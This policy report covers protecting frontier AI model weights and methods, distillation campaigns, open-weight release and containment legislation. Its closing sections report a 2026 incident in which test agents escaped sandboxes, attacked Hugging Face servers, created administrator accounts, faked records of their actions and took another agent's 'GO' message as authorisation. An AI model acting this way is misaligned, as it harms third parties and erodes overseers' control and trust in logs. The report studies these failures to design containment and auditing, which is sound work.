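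The real margin is smaller than 100 days. A thief can shrink each weight to four bits and still have a model that performs decently. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which are used for each token, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous abilities. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file, which the thief in the example could steal in at most 10 days.

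RAND's own limits are far tighter than the one in the example. At SL4, it suggests that all connections together should release no more than about 5% of the size of the weights per year, though it says the figure needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so copying the whole file would take 20 years.

A developer would struggle to sell a model to the public under such a tight limit. At roughly four bytes per token, 50 gigabytes holds 12.5 billion tokens. If 100 million customers each received 1,000 tokens a day, they would use up the year's allowance in three hours. The developer could compress the text or spread customers over many sites, each with its own limit, but every new site would hold another copy of the weights to guard. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, which some called incredibly useful and others thought would be ineffective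 and badly disrupt legitimate use. Given these numbers, the limits seem to suit a model for internal research much better than a popular chatbot. They also become less useful if dangerous abilities appear in much smaller models.

### Confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Confidential computing protects them during that step. The chip does the work in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that the rest of the computer cannot read. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and RAND describe the main steps:

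1. The chip creates an encryption key inside the sealed area and never lets it out.
2. The chip proves its identity and shows which firmware it is running, with a signature based on a key that its manufacturer built in. This proof is called attestation.
3. The weights arrive in encrypted form. Only code that the developer has checked and signed can decrypt them.
4. That code runs the model and releases nothing but the answer.

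With confidential computing, an intruder who controls the rest of the server should see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was the next big step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips.

As of March 2026, important gaps remained, according to Thiergart and colleagues. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the barrier around the memory depends on the computer's main processor, so the AI chip cannot protect itself independently. Commercial designs also don't account for physical attacks or stop an attacker from combining permitted operations into a forbidden one. For example, an attacker can read every weight in a model by repeatedly running a seemingly harmless program that reads a single weight. Chips could guard against this by accepting operations only in an approved order, as a research design called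 Ascend-CC does.

Tamper-resistant hardware protects against attackers with physical access to the machine. It detects attempts to open or probe the chip and can erase the secrets inside in response. The draft standard calls for this protection around the computing cores and memory as well as the key storage, because the weights are unencrypted there during computation. RAND went further in 2024, recommending the development of a sealed device that can run and fine-tune a model but has no command for releasing the weights. Similar devices already protect some of the internet's most sensitive encryption keys, but they hold a tiny amount of data compared with a frontier model.

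### Vetting staff

RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. SL3 therefore includes training on what to report and to whom, as well as background checks.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, which they call sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the top two tiers, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. Employees in the highest tier, the custodians of the weights, repeat the screening every 13 months. Only they may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times.

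The proposal is presented as the closest a private company can come to government clearance, though it may not be strong enough. A company can use only records it can lawfully obtain, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. Official clearances would not be an easy substitute. Thiergart considers the process too slow for the AI industry, where a very high share of technical staff are not US citizens.

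### Where developers stand

Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in late 2023 that tie stronger safeguards to more capable models. In 2024 RAND found that such policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that developers had not publicly stated where they stood on RAND's scale.

There are few outside estimates of developers' security. In the same talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were "at a much lower security point". Thiergart is well placed to judge, as co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with developers' security staff. But the estimate was a personal impression rather than an audit, and it is now eighteen months old. Developers may have improved their security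 since then, and their models have become more attractive to thieves.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, puts current best practice at frontier developers below SL5, the top of the scale. According to the page, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

### The SL5 standard

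The task force published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. The draft's acknowledged contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. It contains 43 controls in 10 families, covering subjects such as access, buildings, staff and suppliers. The controls are additions to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST that many high-security organisations already use.

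The draft is mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. According to the draft, a model at that point earns more from research inside the company than from customers. The design depends on this assumption, because the SL5 network has no connection to the outside world and serves only internal users. The network contains "weight enclaves", even more isolated areas that hold the most sensitive models and run only approved code. Experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave, in a confined part of the wider network.

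Each enclave must fit in one building. Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted disks, since a network connection fast enough to move the weights would also be fast enough for an attacker to steal them. Developers that train a single model across several data centres might have to stop doing so. The paper acknowledges this problem and asks for ideas. One speculative possibility is to carry updates between sites once a day.

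The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first draft covers only the parts that take years to prepare:

- **Buildings.** The secure areas follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material. They need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Builders have to include most of this from the start.
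- **Chips.** A manufacturer has to design security features into a chip before production begins, and those features take years to develop. A developer that asks for them when the chip goes on sale is too late.
- **Workforce.** The company needs vetted custodians, a team that watches for insider threats, and lawyers who know what monitoring each state allows.

A developer that did all this would still have to show that its facilities were secure. In the draft, the company's own security chief certifies them, and the draft lists as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance. The draft's plan for screening incoming data also depends on methods for detecting malicious content that do not yet work against sophisticated attackers.

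SL5 would also be very disruptive. Thiergart warned that the strict separation of information common in secret US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that engineers would not agree to move to remote data centres in the desert. A company that accepted such restrictions alone could fall behind its competitors. The task force sees this as a reason for developers to pay for buildings and chip features in advance but put off the most disruptive working rules until a model is dangerous enough to justify them.

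Some doubt that the weights are worth so much trouble, because rivals may catch up so quickly that a thief gains only a few months' lead. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which anyone can download, about eight months behind the frontier. Thiergart replies that close competition gives states more reason to sabotage each other's models, and that China is not the only state with capable hackers. The risk of sabotage justifies securing a developer's systems, but not necessarily keeping the weights secret. A better argument for secrecy is that a few months can matter a great deal. If a new model is exceptionally good at hacking, the delay gives defenders time to fix flaws before criminals have the same tool. It would matter even more if models could speed up the development of their successors. Any one model may need the strongest protection for less than a year, but the same buildings and staff can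 then protect the next one.

### Protecting ideas

A thief can also steal the methods behind a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights". These include network designs, training recipes and ways of getting better answers from a finished model. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Unlike a stolen model, which is useful at once, a stolen method helps only those with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but they can apply it to every model they build afterwards.

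Methods are much harder to protect than weights. Limits on outgoing data don't protect a secret that fits in a few lines of code or a brief remark. The idea behind the transformer, the network design used in almost all current language models, is short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Methods also appear in documents, chat messages and slides, and people who leave for a competitor remember them. Some methods can be worked out from the weights, so a theft of weights may reveal them too.

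The report lists 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from the earlier framework. Six are new, including former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and drawing secrets out of staff in conversation. The 20 participating experts considered human intelligence the most serious threat. They also judged that even amateurs could use several routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

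Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, which match the same five classes of attacker. The levels rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that no one person has all of it. At level 2, staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it. Level 3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised members. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted spy can reach only one of them. At level 5, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers cannot work on the protected methods from home, face travel restrictions, and may have to live on site.

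The first two levels cost little, and many frontier developers may already meet them. The top two would probably disrupt a research company more than the equivalent protection for weights, because they restrict how people talk and work as well as who can open a file. Strict compartments also prevent researchers from combining ideas from several areas, which they often need to do. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth the expense. That depends partly on how soon someone else would have the same idea, since some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks.

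## What law can do to keep weights confidential

A company that adopts RAND's upper security levels bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, which would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) concludes that Washington must treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to them as a business decision. A legislature can make developers disclose how they protect weights, make them meet a minimum standard, or have the government help them.

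### Disclosure

Disclosure rules place the lightest burden on developers, and the American states have chosen this approach. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has a similar clause on "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

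A duty to publish and follow a plan is only as strong as the plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The median was 21% on risk treatment, which covers protection against theft as well as safeguards against misuse. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, so much better plans are already feasible.

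In many of the frameworks, the company leaves itself room to decide later. It writes that it "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate", or it promises to develop protections without specifying them. An auditor can hardly find a breach of such a promise, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

Nevo, a co-author of RAND's framework, found similar gaps in two companies' plans from 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which does not cover insiders or crime syndicates, for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These findings concern written plans from before SB 53 took effect, and the companies' actual security may have been better or worse.

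The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would not fix vague plans, because the auditor would check only whether a company follows its own plan. The auditor could see the complete plan, but the company could require the auditor to read it on company premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

### Publishing a plan without helping attackers

Attackers can read a published security plan, so the FRONTIER Act lets a developer black out details to protect its cybersecurity, its trade secrets or national security. The developer must say what kind of information it has removed and why, keep the removed text for five years, and send the Commerce Department a complete copy.

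A developer could still black out nearly everything of interest. The bill lets officials challenge excessive redactions in the reports of independent verification organisations (IVOs), but it has no such procedure for frameworks. The Commerce Department could partly fix this by using its power to set standards for justifying redactions.

Much of what the public needs to know would be of little use to an attacker. RAND has published the measures required at each security level. A company can therefore state that it meets SL3, say who checked, and describe in general terms any measures it has not yet adopted. It can keep secret the names of its security products, the layout of its network and the identities of the people with access.

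The complete copies create a further risk, because the department would hold descriptions of every large developer's defences in one place. The bill restricts access to developers' incident and risk reports to staff who need them, and it exempts IVO reports from freedom of information requests. Neither protection expressly covers the complete frameworks, although the general exemption for trade secrets would probably cover them. A simple amendment could extend both protections to the frameworks.

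### A binding minimum

The EU's code of practice goes beyond disclosure. A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, and adopt protections that meet the goal. It may depart from the measures the code lists if it achieves the same objectives. SL3 is meant to stop insiders and organised criminals, so the EU's minimum is roughly comparable to it. Whether a signatory prepares for hostile states depends on which other attackers it expects. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator can see details that the public cannot.

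The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible with regard to theft, since a thief would gain little. But as open-weight models improve, the exemption covers more closed models.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks, including the part on weights, and review them every year. The bill does not specify how demanding the requirements should be. Officials could require only that each framework discuss certain topics, or they could require SL3 for any model with dangerous abilities. A company facing an expensive rule might argue in court that Congress had authorised standards only for the framework document, not for the security of buildings and chips. Congress could prevent that dispute by stating in the bill that the rules may require particular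 levels of protection.

The largest developers would also need an IVO to judge whether their protections are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Theft counts only if it could lead to one of the disasters in the bill's definition. If a hostile state wanted a model mainly to speed up its own AI research, its theft of the model might count for little. The department's minimum requirements would therefore have to cover this case.

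A workable rule would set each model's minimum security level according to its abilities and how the company uses it, since a popular chatbot could hardly operate under SL4's limits on outgoing data.

### A national sprint to SL5

Private companies cannot provide all the protection they need on their own. They do not know which of their employees a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit, and they cannot legally test their defences with every method a hostile state would use. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national programme, led by the White House, to give the country the option of SL5. Developers would not have to adopt every measure at once.

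| Task | Agencies | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Warn companies of plots to steal or sabotage models, and speed up clearances for key staff |
| Penetration tests | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA | Attack important systems every quarter with unknown software flaws, break-ins and insiders' credentials |
| Vetting | CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the Pentagon's vetting agency | Design faster checks for staff with sensitive access |
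| Software | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Find ways to rewrite insecure code and prove that programs behave as intended |
| Facilities | Defense or Energy Department | Build a small secure site, then a full-scale data centre |

The quarterly attacks would produce better evidence than an audit of documents, because they test whether a capable team can get in. Nevo would require companies to fix critical findings quickly, a requirement that an agency could not enforce through a voluntary programme. Stricter vetting may also need changes to employment law. Nevo cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent.

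The cost depends on what the facility has to do. IFP, a think tank, cites RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a larger centre that runs finished models. Nevo puts full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. IFP suggests starting with a small centre for sensitive government work, with chips donated by industry. If a company found that it had trained an exceptionally dangerous model, it could move the weights there. This seems a good first purchase because it would cost little by federal standards and test the design before anyone commits to a full-scale facility.

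### When the government holds the weights

The government would own the full-scale facilities in Nevo's plan, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories. This could protect weights better than most companies can, but it could also put several companies' best models behind one set of defences. Governments lose secrets too. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals across England in 2017, relied on a hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA.

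Officials might also misuse a model in their keeping. In June the Commerce Department needed export controls to restrict one of Anthropic's models, but a government that ran the building where the weights were stored could cut off access or copy the weights without an export control order. The FRONTIER Act offers little protection against such misuse, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

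Congress could reduce these risks by requiring the company's consent to any transfer, except in a defined emergency. It could also require two separate organisations to approve each use, and have an inspector general review the access logs. These rules would need to be in place before the first model arrives, but neither Nevo nor IFP sets them out in detail.

### Copying a model through its answers

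Even perfect security for the weights would not stop distillation, which needs only the answers that a model gives its customers. A company that wants to copy a rival's abilities can proceed as follows:

1. It collects a large set of prompts on the skills it wants, such as programming or planning a long task.
2. It sends them to the rival's model through many accounts and saves the answers, along with any reasoning it can extract.
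3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining answers, token by token.

The method saves money because the first developer has already paid to find good solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail many times before it finds one, but the copier sees only the solution. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House accepts that such copies lack the full capabilities of American models. IFP adds that a small model gains less from a large teacher, so a copier still needs many chips.

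In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic that year accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, The Next Web reports. It later accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts in six weeks, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026).

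The Alibaba figures show why such campaigns are hard to catch:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 42 days ≈ 27 interactions per account per day

Many honest customers use a chatbot that much. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, the whole campaign yielded about 29 billion tokens. A service with 100 million customers would produce more than three times that in one day if each customer received 1,000 tokens. A developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar prompts. The total is also less than 0.1% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro, so distillation on this scale adds skills to a model the copier has already trained at great expense.

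In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's newly released Fable model to build Kimi K3. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment before publication. In September a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations" and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one.

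The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written in the spring, was more cautious. It said that the campaigns' scale suggested they were valuable, but that the public record did not show how much any one company depended on them. The claim that false accounts were used on a large scale now seems well supported. How much Chinese progress they explain is much less certain, and the American companies that supply many of the figures have a commercial interest in the answer.

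### Measures against distillation

In a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, the White House promised to share intelligence with developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible for distillation attacks. The memorandum imposes no penalties. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the memorandum needs specific ways to hold offenders accountable and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

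Antitrust law is an obstacle to the coordination the memorandum promises. If one developer blocks a network of false accounts, the network can move to a competitor, so the two companies need to exchange details quickly. Just Security thinks courts would probably allow this, but company lawyers are cautious without clear guidance. In 2014 federal agencies issued a statement that removed similar doubts about sharing cybersecurity information, and they could issue a similar one for AI developers without a new law. IFP would add a statutory safe harbour that lets courts dismiss antitrust suits over this sharing before the companies have to hand over large numbers of documents.

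The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill from October, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on distillation attacks. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-source developers depend on.

The main proposal for penalties is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced, it would require the State Department to identify foreign attackers and sellers of false accounts within 180 days, and to publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The president could also freeze their American assets. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model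 Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, including the cost of five staff, and expects the penalties to affect very few people and companies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports the bill because distillation lets Chinese companies get around chip controls.

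Critics mainly object to the bill's definition of an attack. Using a model's answers to train another model can qualify if it involves false credentials or evades access controls, but also if it merely breaks terms of service that forbid such training. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time. On a plain reading, a European student who trained a small model on a chatbot's answers could meet the definition. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reported from Taiwan that some experts would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic copying. They also want a public summary of the evidence behind each listing and protection for safety research. With these changes, the bill would be fairer and would still cover every campaign described above.

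Another weakness of the April text is that the vote on the Entity List covers only attackers identified after the first assessment is complete, so the campaigns of 2025 and early 2026 would not trigger it. The president's power to freeze assets does cover those campaigns.

Johnson notes a further objection, that the American developers making the accusations trained their own models on other people's writing and code, mostly without permission, and face lawsuits over it. That weakens their moral complaint, but it has little bearing on whether a hostile military should get the models' abilities.

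Sanctions also come late, because once a company has published a distilled model's weights, other developers can build on it whatever happens to that company. Just Security warns that asset freezes would raise hard questions for American firms whose products already use Chinese open-weight models, and that cloud companies would have to screen their customers more closely. Improving detection would probably bring quicker gains, through clear antitrust guidance, shared lists of suspicious accounts and better identity checks on heavy users.

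### Open-weight models

Weight confidentiality serves no purpose if the developer publishes the weights. The security clause in the FRONTIER Act covers only "nonpublic" weights. Under the bill, publishing weights can count as a substantial modification of the model. The developer would then have to assess the catastrophic risk and report the results by the time of release. Officials could not forbid the release under the bill except in an emergency.

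IFP puts the lag of Chinese and open-weight models behind the frontier at about eight months, the same figure CAISI gave for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, puts it at six to twelve months. Moonshot says its Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beats the other models the company tested. An eight-month lag matters a good deal in fields such as hacking, where IFP estimates that AI's ability doubles about every five months. A model that far behind would have about a third of the leaders' hacking ability.

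Supporters of open release point out that outside researchers can study an open model directly, including for safety. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and no single company can raise the price or withdraw it. Many in Washington also want American open models to compete with Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote the American models and publicise the risks of the Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

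Opponents reply that release is irreversible, and that anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals. If a developer published a model at the frontier, criminals and hostile states would get its abilities at once instead of eight months later. How much harm a release adds depends on what people can already download. Another model of roughly V4-Pro's ability would add little, while the first open model with a new level of hacking skill could add a lot. It would therefore make more sense to delay releasing an unusually dangerous model until defenders have had time to prepare than to restrict open weights in general.

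Such a delay helps only if defenders use it. IFP expects Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, about eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos. It recommends using that time to find and patch flaws in the open-source software that critical infrastructure uses, with AI companies supplying the tools and computing power.

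## Containing models inside the companies that build them

Besides limiting access, outgoing data and false accounts to protect a model from outsiders, developers have to keep the model out of systems it has no permission to use. An AI agent can do much of what a human intruder does, such as running commands, logging in to other machines and writing its own tools, and it starts inside the company's network.

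Containment has to begin well before release. According to IAPS, frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. Testers often switch off some safeguards to measure dangerous abilities, because they cannot learn much about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. Some models are never released, so a rule that takes effect at release never applies to them.

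### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents' activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already used, accounted for a smaller share. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer with no direct internet connection.

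Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but the agents rarely gave up. They left one another messages in a shared service for installing software, and some reached the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, while others read the messages and declined to take part.

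Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

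Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests, so they used an open-weight model on their own machines.

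OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In its technical report, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings.

| Date | What OpenAI staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
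| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face a day later |

OpenAI then shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests.

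No such monitor was running on the July tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI revised its monitoring after the attack, so this is weak evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar attack. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and standing instructions of its public products, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Developers may therefore be able to keep some safeguards on without hiding the abilities they want to measure.

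In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien describe the attack as the first known case in which an AI system, against its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out an attack from start to finish. Claude Mythos Preview had earlier left a sandbox, but a simulated user had told it to, and it attacked no third party.

The problem extends beyond one model and one company. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it described a separate case in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a case in which a Claude agent used social engineering, or manipulating people to gain access or information, during hacking tests permitted by Britain's AI Security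 Institute.

### What a containment duty could require

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they shared a service that did. A duty to isolate test environments should therefore cover indirect routes to the internet and require that no single failure lets a model out. OpenAI now puts high-risk code behind two independent layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the surrounding cluster, and has removed the shared service from that environment. Agents on separate tasks also need isolation from one another. METR found that agents pooling their discoveries reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

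Permissions should be narrow too. Many of OpenAI's workloads shared one set of credentials. If each agent has its own credentials, which cover one task and expire when it ends, a misused credential gives access to fewer systems and investigators can tell which agent used it. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, so a rule should also forbid agents from granting permissions.

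The agents also looked for ways to fake, edit and delete records of their own actions. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it studied contained faked commands, all of them small and obvious trials. It could not rule out that agents had altered other logs afterwards. Developers should therefore send logs to a separate system that agents cannot reach, where even staff cannot change old entries.

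Human approval for outside access is harder to arrange, because nobody can review every action of a large group of agents. The Decoder puts the attack at roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days:

17,600 ÷ 60 hours ≈ 290 actions an hour

A person could instead approve in advance the outside addresses that an experiment may contact, and approve any exceptions later. The approval has to come through a channel that agents cannot imitate. In July one agent paused after writing that attacking Hugging Face was outside its instructions. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

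The missed warnings are the best argument for naming a responsible officer. An OpenAI team saw the message board more than six weeks before the attack, yet the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know what it meant. An officer with authority over all internal tests could stop a run, and nobody could restart it without that officer's written approval. OpenAI is now defining who may make such decisions. According to CSET, the EU's code of practice already requires internal structures that assign clear responsibility for risk.

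Even a clear chain of command may be too slow. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At July's average pace, agents would take about 290 more actions in that hour. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

Containment also slows research. The first strict controls OpenAI introduced after the attack came "at the cost of research velocity". A company that contains its models carefully can fall behind a competitor that doesn't, which is a good reason to impose the duty on all of them.

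### Rules on internal use

The FRONTIER Act's list of what a safety framework must cover includes protecting unreleased weights but not containment. A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still have an incident like July's, in which the model kept running on OpenAI's servers while its agents attacked another company.

According to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, said at an event in August that it assumes developers will contain their models. Subramanyam proposed adding explicit guidelines on how they should do so, but was still asking for advice on how to write them into law.

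The U.S. House of Representatives bill addresses internal use in other ways. Large developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally. Like California's law, the bill would require summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter. The IVOs that assess the largest developers would also have to cover internal use and report at least every six months.

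These intervals are long enough that the whole affair, from the agents' first message on 12 May to the end of the attack on 13 July, could have fallen between two quarterly summaries. A developer could also argue that such an intrusion did not belong in a summary because it fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Whether the company would have to report it as an incident is a separate question.

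IAPS has drafted a single standard for internal-use reports that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. Covino and colleagues want such reports to cover a model's means, motives and opportunities for causing harm on its own. They also propose applying the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 as soon as a company starts using a model internally.

They also propose that Congress ask developers how often in the past year an internal model exceeded its permissions, and how many of those cases they disclosed. Officials would learn more from these numbers than from a general summary, but the companies that look hardest for violations would seem the worst. Officials would therefore also need to ask how each company searched.

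Twenty advocacy groups went further in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They want binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and more scrutiny of models before companies use them internally.

### Models that may never be released

In July OpenAI described the research model behind most of the attack as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July, agents running a second model that the company did not intend to release gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, according to OpenAI's technical report.

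Keeping a model inside the company therefore does not make it safe, and outsiders learn less about it. The advocacy groups complained in the letter published by ARI that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

If developers keep their best models for internal use, duties triggered by release, such as the transparency reports in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, will no longer cover those models. Containment duties should therefore begin when a developer first connects a model to tools. At OpenAI, that would have been during training, when the first message board appeared.

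### Checking compliance and keeping rules current

A containment duty does little good if nobody outside the company can tell whether it is being obeyed. The inquiry into the July attack is a useful test of whether outsiders can. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, and their analysis was 91 pages long, according to Fortune (2026).

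OpenAI set the inquiry's scope and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into the company's own systems. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The researchers could not rule out that these agents had misled them.

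Even so, they established how many agents took part and what the agents were trying to do, and discovered the faked records. Outsiders can evidently check a lot once a company gives them access. OpenAI gave access voluntarily, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give auditors a right of access to records, staff and systems.

Containment is also easier to inspect than a model's intentions. An inspector can try to reach the internet from a test machine, list the accounts with administrator rights, attempt to change an old log entry and send the responsible officer a mock alert at night. These tests don't require access to the weights or the training methods. Passing them would not prove that the containment works. OpenAI had tested its sandbox too, and the agents got out through flaws that were unknown at the time. Inspectors would have to repeat their tests regularly, using agents as capable as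 the ones the company needs to contain.

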